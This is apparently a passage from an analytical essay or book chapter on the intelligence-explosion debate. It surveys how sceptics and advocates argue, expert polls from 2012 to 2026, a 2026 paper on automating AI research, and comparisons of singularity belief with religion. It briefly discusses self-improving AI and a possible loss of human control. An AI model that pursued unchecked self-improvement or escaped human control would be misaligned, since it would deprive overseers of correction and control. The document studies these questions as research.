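Advocates and sceptics both argue sometimes from past trends and sometimes from causes, choosing whichever method suits the claim they are defending. Kurzweil, an advocate, extrapolated from trends, while Allen, a sceptic, asked how things work. Hanson and Yudkowsky reversed these roles. Hanson, who doubted that one machine would rapidly outpace all others, relied on historical growth, while Yudkowsky warned that history would mislead. Walsh used both methods, arguing from causes when he criticised Chalmers and then citing the slow rise in IQ scores as a trend.

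A trend can predict well even if nobody knows why it holds, but the trend alone doesn't show when it will stop. An account of causes may identify what could stop or speed up a trend, but it can sound convincing and still leave out the factor that matters. Allen and Greaves made this mistake when they assumed that AI must wait for brain science. A forecast is most credible when a measured trend and a tested cause support the same conclusion.

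Advocates and sceptics can easily talk past each other, as they did in autumn 2026. Steven Pinker, long a sceptic, objected to treating intelligence as a quantity that one can extrapolate from animals to superintelligence. Any intelligent system, he wrote, is good at some problems and not others, and it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. Alexander, in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, answered that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that at some point such models will exceed human intelligence.

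Scott Alexander, who wrote that letter, is right that ranking models does not require a precise unit. But a series can keep rising without ever reaching a given level, as in Walsh's example of the system that never gets to 2, so the last step of his argument needs evidence about the size of future gains. The large recent gains are some evidence. He still does not answer Pinker's other point, that some knowledge can be gained only as fast as experiments can be run.

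Comparisons with older technologies raise the same difficulty. In his essay *2023*, Dean Ball asks whether AI is "a new thing under the sun" or fits the pattern of earlier technologies. The answer depends on which features one compares. Companies need time to buy AI, learn to use it and rearrange their work around it, much as factories did with electric motors. But an electric motor cannot take over the research of the engineers who design motors. Earlier technologies are therefore a better guide to how fast offices will change than to how fast AI research will change.

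### Is the quarrel really about history?

The political scientists Mark Fisher and John Severini think that technical knowledge will not resolve the dispute. In *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), they argue that people who disagree about AI's future are mostly disagreeing about the history and philosophy of technological change. They ask only whether human-level AI is coming and will transform society, not whether it will be good or bad.

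Fisher and Severini call people who expect the transformation "transformationalists" and trace their reasoning to the singularitarians. They write that Vinge set the pattern by combining accelerating technology, an intelligence explosion and competition, since people who stand to gain so much will try to get there first. In the strong form, which they attribute to Kurzweil, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft, the transformation is inevitable. In the weak form, it is only likely. Their example is Bostrom, who says it depends on present trends continuing and superintelligence being feasible, and regards both as probable but not certain.

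The "skeptics" are a looser group. Weak sceptics also forecast the distant future but prefer a different curve, such as Modis's S-shaped one. Strong sceptics doubt that long-range forecasts are meaningful or worth much attention. Fisher and Severini include the philosopher Margaret Boden in this group, and note that the economist Daron Acemoglu deliberately limited his estimates of AI's effects to ten years. Fisher and Severini criticise Modis as strongly as Kurzweil, because he also fits one curve to many unrelated processes.

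According to Fisher and Severini, everyone in the debate has to answer three questions, knowingly or not:

1. Can intelligence be non-biological, and would we recognise it?
2. Over what period can anyone sensibly forecast technology?
3. Will progress accelerate, stay steady or stagnate?

For the third question, they imagine a race between innovations and bottlenecks, the obstacles that hold up further innovation. If bottlenecks win, progress stagnates, and if the two keep pace, it stays steady. If innovations win, each makes the next one easier and the world heads for a singularity. They say science cannot prove an answer to any of the three questions.

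Hanson and Yudkowsky's exchange supports them best of the three. Both men knew the same facts about farming, evolution and Engelbart, but drew opposite lessons because they disagreed about which precedents were relevant. Kurzweil and Allen's exchange supports them in part. Their dispute over whether "laws" of progress can be trusted is about history, but their dispute over the genome is about biology, and the assumption that AI must wait for an understanding of the brain was a technical claim that engineers overtook. Walsh and Yampolskiy's exchange supports them least. Only a little of Walsh's case depends on the course of history, and at least one of his objections looks much weaker than it did in 2016 because AI systems have changed.

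None of these exchanges involves the first of the three questions. Allen, Walsh and Hanson all accepted that machines could one day be as intelligent as people. The third question looks less philosophical than Fisher and Severini suggest, since their race between innovations and bottlenecks is close to what researchers try to measure when they estimate feedback strength. Fisher and Severini also treat the long fall in research productivity as contrary to what transformationalists expect. This disagreement is partly about arithmetic, because a feedback loop can continue despite such a fall, as the history of computer chips indicates.

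Their division also puts some people who agree in different camps and some who disagree in the same one. Hanson expected the economy to double within months, which makes him a transformationalist by their definition, yet he was the sceptic in his debate with Yudkowsky. Walsh expected superhuman AI by about the middle of the century but thought its effects might be less dramatic than either optimists or pessimists believed. The thesis works well for arguments about the next century or the whole of human history, but less well for arguments about the next few years, where new evidence arrives every month.

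### Who has to prove what?

Fisher and Severini argue that transformationalists have to show that machine intelligence is possible, that the historical process stays much the same over long periods, and that technology will keep improving exponentially. The strong form of the claim requires certainty about all three, which in their view rests more on "a sort of faith in technology" than on science. Someone who claims only that a transformation is likely has less to prove, as does someone who argues from a mechanism, as Yudkowsky did, and needs no smooth exponential.

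Salvaggio (2025), in *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics*, makes the same point about policy. He argues that speculation about future harm is limited only by imagination, so people should establish which harms are most likely before they act. He thinks the evidence that AI is heading towards superintelligence is flimsy, and he complains that experts often do not distinguish between types of AI.

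Advocates usually reply that the stakes are too high to wait for proof. Much of this disagreement disappears if one separates believing a claim from taking precautions in case it is true. Suppose that a safety measure costs $1 billion and would reduce the chance of a $1,000 billion disaster by half a percentage point. It prevents an expected loss of $5 billion, so it is worth buying even for someone who thinks the disaster very unlikely and the advocates' case unproven.

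But the half a percentage point needs evidence behind it. If a large enough imagined loss could make up for any lack of evidence, the calculation would justify every precaution anyone could think of, including contradictory ones. Someone who fears that a rival country will reach superintelligence first can use the same calculation to argue for going faster, much as Yudkowsky argued for haste in 2000. Fisher and Severini warn that this kind of reasoning could be self-fulfilling. If human-level AI does become inevitable, they write, it will largely be because enough powerful competitors believed that it was. High stakes are therefore a reason to investigate a claim seriously, but they do not show what to do about it.

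Some sceptics refuse to argue about probabilities. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* says the real objection is to the framing. It quotes the linguist Emily Bender, who laments how news coverage decides who counts as an expert, and it argues that journalists accept what AI developers tell them while ignoring critics. Developers may well overestimate their technology, but a complaint about who gets to speak does not show that their estimates are wrong. An official deciding on a rule also still needs some estimate.

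In an essay of 22 November 2026, Dan Williams, a philosopher at the University of Sussex, tries to say what a sceptic can still reasonably maintain. He describes a "superintelligence perspective" made up of three predictions: AI will do most of the work of building better AI within a few years, this will quickly lead to systems far more capable than people at almost every mental task, and those systems will transform the world very soon after they arrive, perhaps by fitting a century of technological progress into a decade.

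Williams leans towards doubting this, but he wants to doubt it responsibly. For him, a responsible sceptic does not call current models fancy autocomplete, deny abilities they already have, confidently announce that deep learning is about to stop improving, or assume that human abilities rest on something mysterious that no machine could have. He counts Pinker and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan among the responsible sceptics. In the interview *Dan Williams on Why AI (Probably) Won't Kill Us*, Williams told Yascha Mounk that he expects a change at least as large as the Industrial Revolution, in a much shorter time.

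He has reason to insist on this standard, because many critics have a poor record of predicting what AI can do. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, forecasters with a proven record gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI achieved one in July 2025. By contrast, Williams thinks that a scenario for the years up to 2026, written in 2021 by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, has held up surprisingly well. Two cases are a small sample, and predicting test results correctly does not make someone right about an intelligence explosion. But the two cases are evidence against assuming that the sceptical forecast is automatically safer.

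Williams's case for scepticism starts from the principle that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, so we should not expect the largest and fastest change in history without strong reasons. This puts the initial burden of proof on advocates, but how heavy it is depends on what AI is compared with, as it did for Hanson and Yudkowsky. The burden is heavy if the comparison is with inventions in general, because very few have transformed the world within years, but it may be lighter if the comparison is only with the few inventions that could help design their successors.

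Williams knows of no conclusive reason for doubt, so he says that sceptics have to admit they might be wrong, and that this possibility should weigh heavily on collective decisions. He adds that even the best reasons concern speed and scale. Self-improvement may be slower than advocates expect, superintelligence more uneven and the transformation more gradual, but advocates may still be right about the direction of change.

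Many sceptics had conceded the direction of AI progress long before. Allen and Greaves thought that a singularity might one day occur, and Walsh expected superhuman machines within a few decades. This concession is important, but it doesn't settle most of the practical disagreement, which is about speed. Governments can correct their mistakes as they go if AI takes 40 years to transform the economy, but if it takes two, they will have to rely largely on whatever they prepared beforehand.

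## Have AI researchers changed their minds?

AI researchers expect human-level AI much sooner than they did ten years ago, but their answers about an intelligence explosion hardly changed between 2016 and 2023. Journalists often miss this because they treat human-level AI, superintelligence and an intelligence explosion as a single event. A researcher can expect machines to match people by 2040 and still doubt that they will quickly surpass us.

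### Two early polls

In 2012 and 2013 the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom polled people at a conference on the philosophy of AI and at conferences on general AI, members of the Greek AI association, and the 100 most cited authors in the field. They wrote to 549 people, and 170 (31 per cent) replied. They asked by what year there would be a 50 per cent chance that a machine could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median answer was 2040 among all respondents and 2050 among the most cited authors.

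They also asked how soon superintelligence would follow. The median answer was a 10 per cent chance within two years and a 75 per cent chance within thirty. The typical respondent therefore expected superintelligence, but not a sudden jump to it. The sample probably leaned towards enthusiasts, since 72 of the 170 replies came from attendees of the conferences on general AI.

Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, distrusted this sample and instead asked the fellows of the AAAI when we would achieve superintelligence, as Bostrom defined it. He received replies from 80 of 193 fellows (41 per cent). Nobody chose the next ten years, 7.5 per cent chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5 per cent chose more than 25 years, and 25 per cent chose never. His article in *MIT Technology Review* in September 2016 had the headline "No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity".

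Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, and Stuart Russell, the textbook author, replied in the same magazine that November. They pointed out that Etzioni had asked when superintelligence would arrive, not whether it would be dangerous, and that someone who expects it in 30 years can still be very worried about it. They added that more than half of Müller and Bostrom's respondents had given at least a 15 per cent chance that human-level AI would turn out badly for humanity.

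The two polls' results also differ less than Etzioni thought. The most cited authors in the earlier poll put human-level AI at 2050 and gave only even odds that superintelligence would follow within 30 years. That suggests a date around 2080, which falls within Etzioni's "more than 25 years".

### Four surveys by AI Impacts

AI Impacts has run the longest series of surveys. It invites researchers who have recently published at leading machine learning venues. Nearly all the questions stayed the same from 2016 to 2023, according to its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the 2022 and 2023 surveys. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a news article from the Hungarian outlet Portfolio, describes the latest survey, which AI Impacts carried out in December 2024 and published in September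 2026.

| Survey | Replies | Response rate | Even odds that machines can do every task | Even odds that machines can do every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 2,052, of which 1,580 analysed | 10% | 2042 | 2098 |

For the first date, respondents had to imagine machines that could do every task unaided, better and more cheaply than human workers. This is a much higher standard than Müller and Bostrom's, so the dates from the two series are not comparable. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) nevertheless puts them in one sequence and finds a consistent shift towards earlier estimates, although its figures go from about mid-century to 2061 and then back to 2047. In the AI Impacts series, the date barely moved for six years, then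 moved 13 years earlier between the summer of 2022 and the autumn of 2023, after the release of ChatGPT.

In the question about an intelligence explosion, respondents say how likely an argument is to be broadly correct. The argument is that if AI systems do nearly all research and development, improvements in AI will speed up technological progress, including progress in AI, and that this feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times as fast in less than five years.

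In 2016, 12 per cent of respondents thought it "quite likely" that the argument was correct, 17 per cent "likely", 21 per cent "about even", 24 per cent "unlikely" and 26 per cent "quite unlikely". The most sceptical answer was the most common. Half of the respondents thought the argument was probably wrong, and fewer than a third thought it was probably correct. The median answer was only just "about even", so a headline that researchers gave even odds would have hidden most of this.

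Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in the preprint of the same paper, compare the median answers over seven years:

| Statement | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The explosion argument is broadly correct | 41–60% | 41–60% | 41–60% |
| Progress is explosive 2 years after human-level AI | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Progress is explosive 30 years after human-level AI | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| AI is vastly better than people 2 years after human-level AI | 10% | 10% | 10% |
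| AI is vastly better than people 30 years after human-level AI | 50% | 60% | 60% |

Each question went to only some of the respondents, between 213 and 386 people. Opinion could also have shifted somewhat within the 41–60 per cent band without changing the median. Still, these answers barely changed, even though researchers' forecast for human-level AI moved 13 years earlier in one survey. Grace and colleagues conclude that the median participant did not expect an explosion but took the possibility seriously. Portfolio gives new dates and risk estimates from the 2024 survey, but no new answer to the explosion question.

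The wording may explain some of this stability. The argument is about what would happen if AI did nearly all research, so a researcher could come to expect this decades sooner without changing their mind about what would follow. It also covers technology as a whole, including drugs and power stations as well as software, so a researcher might believe that AI could speed up AI research tenfold in five years and still reject the argument as stated. On the other hand, the argument is only that the loop "could" have this effect, which makes it easier to accept.

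The 2023 survey also asked respondents to imagine that the field had received only half as much of a given input over the previous decade, and to estimate how much progress would have been lost. They thought that a slower fall in the price of computing would have hurt most, and that halving researcher effort or progress in algorithms would have hurt least. If they are right, the feedback would be weaker than advocates hope, because a huge number of automated researchers sharing the same chips would achieve less. But so many people answered that all progress would have been lost, or none, that Grace and colleagues suspect some had misunderstood the question.

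### How wording moves the dates

Occupations consist of tasks, so a machine that can do every task can presumably do every occupation. Yet respondents in 2022 expected machines to be able to do every occupation 104 years after they could do every task, and respondents in 2024 put the gap at 56 years. Before answering about all occupations, respondents had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then name a job that machines would take over late. Nobody knows why they expected such a gap, but thinking about particular jobs may have made them more cautious. Some may also have been thinking about when employers would use the machines, although they had been told not to.

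The form of the question matters too. AI Impacts gave half of the respondents three probabilities, 10, 50 and 90 per cent, and asked for the year that matched each one. It gave the other half three dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years away, and asked for the probabilities. In 2023 the first group gave machines even odds of doing every task within 17 years, and the second group gave them even odds within 34 years. AI Impacts assigned respondents to the groups at random, so the 17-year difference comes from the form of the question.

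The published date combines the two. For each person, Grace and colleagues fit a smooth curve through the three answers, then average everybody's curves and find the year when the average reaches 50 per cent. The year 2047 therefore summarises very scattered opinions, and few respondents may have had that year in mind. A journalist could have reported from the same survey that researchers expect human-level AI in 2040 or in the twenty-second century, depending on the question chosen.

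Changes between surveys are more reliable than the dates themselves, because the biases from wording should be similar each time. In 2023 even the group that gave later dates expected machines to do every task within 34 years, less than the combined figure of 37 years from the year before. So researchers had moved toward earlier dates on this question. But of 18 narrower milestones that AI Impacts had asked about in 2016, respondents in the later surveys expected 15 to come later than the 2016 group had.

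### Who answers

About nine in ten of the researchers AI Impacts contacted in December 2024 did not take part. People with strong opinions about the future of AI may be more likely to reply, but Grace and colleagues found little sign of this in the 2022 and 2023 surveys. They paid participants and revealed little about the subject in the invitation, and most groups responded at similar rates. Only 7.6 per cent of respondents had thought a great deal about when machines would become smarter than people. This eases the concern about bias, but it also means that most forecasts came from people who had not studied the question closely.

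Self-selection can greatly affect survey results. Organisers of a public event at Harvard on the dangers of AI asked the audience one of AI Impacts' questions, about the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similar disaster. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer of around 50 per cent. The median among researchers was 5 per cent in 2023 and 10 per cent in the 2024 survey. In the 2024 survey, 34 per cent of respondents wanted faster progress over the next five years and 34 per cent wanted slower.

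The AI Impacts samples probably include too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at academic venues. This could affect the answers. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 and found that academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than people at the companies. One company scientist said that "though it is mocked, the term singularity is good", because they could not foresee what would come after such fast self-improvement. Only two of the 25 disliked the term "intelligence explosion", and both worked in universities.

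These interviews are better evidence of researchers' reasons than of how common each view is. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, some found by searching for papers on subjects such as "intelligence explosion" and others through personal contacts. It is therefore not surprising that 20 of the 25 interviewees called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The split between companies and universities has at least two possible causes. Company researchers see new models months before anyone else, and they work among people who have staked their careers on rapid progress.

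### Does technical skill help with forecasting?

Grace and colleagues warn that their respondents are experts in AI but not in forecasting. Some of the 2023 forecasts can already be compared with events. Respondents thought AI would need 22 years to prove theorems fit for the top mathematics journals, and 27 years to solve a long-standing problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Williams reports that a mathematician working with Claude has proved the Riemann hypothesis, which is one of those problems. That may not count as AI solving the problem, but the forecast of 2050 now looks far too late.

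Respondents also expected AI to take 19 years to research and write a high-quality paper on machine learning. An automated system has since produced a paper that passed peer review, though only for a workshop, where standards are lower than at a main conference.

Averaging many guesses cancels individual errors, but not when most people err in the same direction. Specialists in forecasting have not clearly done better. Those who thought a gold medal at the mathematical Olympiad so unlikely had a record of accurate predictions. A 2022 study cited by Grace and colleagues found that such forecasters gave a median chance of 0.38 per cent that AI will cause human extinction by 2100, while AI experts gave a median of 3 per cent. Nobody can yet check which group is closer.

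These misses are evidence that researchers underestimated how soon AI would do certain kinds of intellectual work, especially mathematics. They are weaker evidence about an intelligence explosion, because no forecast of one has yet been tested.

### The panels of 2025 and 2026

In March 2025 the AAAI published the report of a new presidential panel on the future of AI research. Of the 475 people who answered its survey, most of them academics, 76 per cent thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), a common name for human-level AI. The question covered only current approaches, so a respondent could hold this view and still expect a new method to produce AGI within ten years.

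The Forecasting Research Institute questions the same panel of experts repeatedly, so it can track how individuals change their minds. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports that the median expert saw an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. If that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050, while the institute's "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record of prediction, expected it in 2047. To count as AGI, AI had to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

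The institute often asks its experts to predict what the panel will say, and their answers are easy to misreport. It once asked what share of the panel would describe AI in 2030 as closest to a scenario of rapid progress, and the average answer was 23 per cent. Its report first presented this as the probability of rapid progress, then corrected the wording after a reader complained. The two figures can differ greatly, because an expert who is sure that progress will be rapid, but expects most colleagues not to admit it, would predict a low share.

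A small poll by the news site Cybernews is useful because it separated the terms. It questioned 103 authors of AI papers online between 1 and 9 October 2026, and Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports the results:

| | Already exists | Will never exist |
|---|---|---|
| AGI | 22.3% | 3.9% |
| AI that improves itself recursively | 26.2% | 2.9% |

Only 5.9 per cent of respondents thought that superintelligence already existed. About as many thought that recursive self-improvement was already happening as thought that AGI already existed, which would be strange if recursive self-improvement meant a runaway process. Cybernews defined it as a system that helps to make a better version of itself, which can then continue the process with little human involvement. Respondents who focused mainly on the word "helps" could say that this had happened without believing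 in an intelligence explosion.

More than half of the respondents thought AGI would need a fundamental breakthrough. For superintelligence the figure was 69.6 per cent, according to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*. Comparing these numbers with the AAAI's 76 per cent cannot show that scepticism is declining, because the questions and samples were too different.

### Selman, Hofstadter and Hinton

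Bart Selman described a change of mood among AI researchers in *Intelligence Explosion*, his slides for a Future of Life Institute conference in early 2015. He recalled that the AAAI panel he chaired with Eric Horvitz in 2009 had seen no urgent need for action, and that warnings had come from outside the field and seemed alarmist. Five years later, he wrote, "a good fraction" of AI researchers felt differently because progress appeared to be accelerating dramatically.

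Selman's main reason was that machines had begun to see and hear. For 50 years, researchers had written programs for reasoning and planning and assumed that something else would supply information about the world. In Selman's view, Stanley, the driverless car that won a desert race in 2005, drove almost blind. Once perception worked, all those older techniques became useful to robots as well. He also admitted that researchers had not seen this coming, and that many had given up on neural networks, the method behind the advance. The basic ideas dated from the 1980s but had needed several orders of magnitude more data and computing power.

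Selman's title asks whether an intelligence explosion is science or fiction, but his evidence concerns human-level AI. Better perception is a reason to expect capable robots sooner, but it is little evidence about whether each generation of AI would design a better one. He also acknowledged that some problems, such as common sense, remained unsolved. His example, borrowed from Etzioni, was a sentence in which a large ball crashes through a table "because it was made of Styrofoam", and the reader must work out that "it" is the table. Language models now handle such sentences easily.

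In 2008 Douglas Hofstadter doubted Kurzweil's timetable but feared what would happen if it proved right. As late as 2022 he mocked GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, for answering nonsensical questions as if they made sense. In an interview with the game designer Amy Jo Kim in mid-2023, he said it was traumatic when "some of your most core beliefs about the world start collapsing". He had thought machines with human-level intelligence were too far away to worry about, but now he thought they might soon surpass people and leave humanity looking very small. The subject depressed him every day.

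Douglas Hofstadter had always thought it would be terrible for machines to overtake humans, but he came to expect it sooner. He had believed that real thinking required something like the loops of self-reference he had written about since the 1970s, and then he saw much simpler networks do things he had considered impossible for them. He had no new theory of self-improvement. His surprise is good evidence that his old theory was wrong, but weaker evidence for any particular forecast.

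Geoffrey Hinton, one of the inventors of deep learning, and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with him, changed their minds at about the same time, again mainly about timing. When Hinton left Google in May 2023, he told the *New York Times* that he had thought AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or even further, and that he no longer thought so. That July, Bengio told a US Senate subcommittee that he had cut his estimate for human-level AI from decades or centuries to between a few years and a couple of decades.

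### The paper of September 2026

Hinton and Bengio went further on 28 September 2026, when they and 20 others published *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). The paper defines an intelligence explosion as a dramatic acceleration of AI progress, driven by AI, that compresses years of advances into months or less. Their co-authors include Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and Eric Horvitz, Selman's co-chair in 2009. *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026) reports that the group wrote in a personal capacity and that a Cambridge University programme on AI policy published the paper.

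The paper makes several claims with decreasing confidence. It says that AI will automate much more of AI research over the next few years, and that full automation in that time "should be taken seriously". It adds that full automation might set off an explosion through better software alone, and that an explosion might have extreme consequences, including a loss of human control.

Chan and colleagues give two main reasons for thinking an explosion is possible. One is the size of the workforce. If AI systems reached the level of expert researchers and cost about as much to run as today's systems, a single leading company could run the equivalent of millions of top researchers, where it now employs thousands. The other is feedback strength. Earlier work by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill found central values of r between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. If r stayed at that level after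 full automation and nothing else got in the way, the pace of progress would rise tenfold in about a year and a half.

The requirement that r stay at that level is demanding. In the growth equation used for feedback strength, with λ = 1, the pace is proportional to capability raised to the power 1 − 1/r. A tenfold rise in pace therefore requires software to become about 130 times as efficient if r = 1.9, but a million times as efficient if r = 1.2. The forecast assumes that returns measured on past improvements will persist through a very long series of new ones, and the paper acknowledges that the data are limited and the models stylised.

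The paper also discusses what might prevent an explosion:

- **Computing power.** If researchers need ever larger experiments as their leading models grow, the available data suggest that software alone could not cause an explosion. Chan and colleagues consider it unclear whether they do.
- **Data.** The supply of text on the internet will grow too slowly to support even today's pace beyond 2028. AI can generate its own training data in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, but this may not work in fields such as biology.
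- **Stubborn tasks.** Nobody has good data on which research tasks will resist automation or how much they would slow the rest.
- **Waiting.** Long training runs could hold up progress, and it is unclear how far developers can get round them.

Chan and colleagues conclude that an explosion is consistent with the evidence. They say that the gains from automating AI research have not yet reached the threshold for one, though newer systems are probably getting close. They add that even AI that outperforms people at everything might not speed up technology much, because experiments, supply chains and regulation take time. They want governments to require companies to report how far they have automated their research, to prepare ways of slowing it down, and to plan for the consequences.

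The list of names is impressive, but it is not a representative sample of the field. Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth had argued for a software explosion before they joined it, and Clark's company is trying to automate its own research. Horvitz reported his panel's doubts about an explosion in 2009, and in 2026 he put his name to a paper calling for governments to prepare for one. He may not have changed his mind, because the 2009 report gave the panel's opinion and not necessarily his own, and a person can think preparation urgent while considering an explosion unlikely. The signatures are therefore firm evidence that the idea has become respectable, but weaker evidence of how likely its supporters think an explosion is.

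There are other signs of respectability. Field and colleagues note that one of the largest machine learning conferences accepted a workshop on recursive self-improvement for 2026. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) lists several new companies in the field, including Recursive and Ricursive Intelligence.

### Researchers who remain unconvinced

Researchers who doubt an intelligence explosion object to different parts of the idea. François Chollet, who created a widely used deep-learning software library, disputed the self-improvement mechanism in a 2017 essay. He argued that intelligence depends on its surroundings. A person's abilities come largely from a body, a culture and tools that others have built, so a brain cannot become vastly more powerful by redesigning itself alone. He also thought that self-improving systems already exist, such as science, where researchers use their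 discoveries to build better instruments and make further discoveries. Yet in his view science advances at a steady pace while the resources it uses grow exponentially.

Science is a good comparison because it includes the bottlenecks that abstract arguments leave out. But the claim that scientific progress is steady requires a unit of progress, the same problem that undermined Kurzweil's charts. The advocates' argument also starts from AI replacing scientists, which scientific instruments have never done.

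Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, has long argued that language models will not reach human-level intelligence, because they learn from text and lack a working model of the physical world. He expects machines to match people eventually, by another method. His objection matters for the next few years, but if language models can do enough research to help find that other method, they might contribute to an intelligence explosion without being as intelligent as people.

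The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor mainly doubt the predicted effects of AI. They consider it a "normal technology", like electricity or the internet, that changes the world only as fast as people and institutions can adopt it. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a report on what might follow human-level AI, treats their view as a serious possibility alongside superintelligence. Like other comparisons with older technologies, theirs fits hospitals, courts and factories better than research inside an AI company.

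Other researchers accept that AI can improve itself but question how much follows from that. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a 2025 research system, proposes changes to its own code, tests them and keeps versions that work well. Some of the changes make it better at finding further changes, so it fits a literal reading of "recursive self-improvement". *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) points out that such results do not by themselves show a self-sustaining acceleration of general intelligence.

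## Is belief in the singularity religious, and does ridicule settle anything?

Chollet, LeCun and the other unconvinced researchers dispute steps in the argument, but many critics object to the believers instead, often complaining that singularitarians have invented a religion for people who like computers. John Horgan made a similar complaint at the 2008 summit, and *IEEE Spectrum*'s editors put the word "Rapture" in the title of their editorial that year. Several scholars have worked out the comparison with religion in detail, and they draw more modest conclusions from it than those who use it to ridicule believers.

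### A joke from science fiction

Some evangelical Christians expect a Rapture, in which Jesus will take the faithful up to heaven before a time of disaster on earth. According to SF Encyclopedia, a character in the Scottish novelist Ken MacLeod's *The Cassini Division* (1998) calls the singularity "the Rapture for nerds". By 2012 the phrase was familiar enough for Charles Stross and Cory Doctorow to call their comic novel *The Rapture of the Nerds*. A review of that novel in the Los Angeles Review of Books describes MacLeod's use of the phrase as "clearly dismissive and ironic".

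People who repeat the joke seldom mention that the nerds in MacLeod's book turn out to be right. They get their Rapture, and their uploaded minds are conscious. In *The True Knowledge vs. the Rapture for Nerds*, a review of the novel, Shalizi quotes the phrase while listing the singularity among the book's "Deep Issues in politics and ethics".

The mockery is older than the phrase. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction quotes a 1994 issue of the magazine *Science Fiction Eye*, in which a writer treats excited talk about the singularity as a symptom of an "illness" whose sufferers think it pointless to work in "doomed" industries such as microelectronics and genetic engineering. Some of the earliest jokes came from science fiction, where people knew the idea well.

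In *the rapture of the nerds* (2009), a blogger connects the phrase with uploading and lists the attractions: immortality, freedom from a decaying body, faster thought and the ability to be in many places at once. This is close to what Kurzweil's wing of the movement hoped for. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion involves neither uploading nor eternal life, so finding uploading absurd is no reason to reject it.

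### The scholars' comparison

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, made the fullest academic comparison in *Apocalyptic AI* (2010). He set popular books by Hans Moravec, Kurzweil and others beside ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses, texts that foretell the end of the present world. In both, he found that the writer feels out of place in the world, expects a perfect new one to replace it soon, and expects people to receive better bodies so that they can live there. The modern books differ in that evolution or technological progress, rather than God, guarantees this outcome.

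Geraci also argued that such promises bring AI and robotics researchers attention, prestige and money. His explanations of why the ideas appeal to people and how people use them could be correct even if the forecasts are true.

The likeness is closer for some singularitarians than for others:

| Apocalyptic belief | Singularitarian counterpart | Where the likeness weakens |
|---|---|---|
| A sudden break with history is near | Vinge's event horizon, Kurzweil's "rupture" | Chalmers allows centuries, and some accounts spread the change over decades |
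| The faithful escape death | Uploading, life extension, cryonics | Yudkowsky now expects superintelligence to kill everyone |
| A few people understand what is coming | Kurzweil's singularitarian, who has understood the singularity and reflected on it | Yudkowsky's *Principles* required a singularity for everyone |
| A supernatural power brings it about | None | The *Principles* required a natural event |

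Critics sometimes respond to the second row by pointing out that apocalypses include damnation as well as salvation, so Yudkowsky's dread counts as religious too. But if both hope and terror count as religious, so does almost any forecast of enormous change, including a physicist's warning about nuclear war. We then learn very little about singularitarians in particular from the comparison.

Eden reports that many critics in his 2013 volume saw the singularity as a religious idea, and cites two chapters. Diane Proudfoot's chapter deals with the hope of living forever as software. This hope faces a philosophical difficulty that would remain even if the technology worked perfectly. If engineers can make one working copy of a person's mind, they can make two, and the two copies cannot both be that one person. Anyone who expects to survive by uploading has to explain why a single copy would be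 the same person when neither of two copies would be. Again, this is a problem for uploading, not for the idea of machines that design machines.

Selmer Bringsjord, Alexander Bringsjord and Paul Bello wrote the other chapter, "Belief in The Singularity Is Fideistic". A fideist holds a belief on faith, without evidence or argument to support it. Their reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. Some beliefs concern events that are weighty, unseen and remote in time. The standard examples in Western philosophy are the miracles of Christianity.
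2. People can defend such a belief by rational argument from premises or by evidence from experience.
3. The case for the singularity fails on both counts.
4. So those who believe in it are fideists.

The three authors say they are not concluding that the singularity won't happen. They add that some theologians have defended fideism in religion, but they doubt that anyone should take it seriously in science and engineering.

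Step 4 goes too far even if step 3 is right. Chalmers gave premises for his conclusion, and a person who relies on an argument with a false premise is mistaken but still has an argument. The charge also fits fewer people than it did in 2013. Someone who cites estimates of feedback strength and puts the chance of an explosion at 30 per cent may be relying on weak evidence, but not on faith. The charge still fits people who are certain, a point Fisher and Severini also made.

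### What the likeness can show

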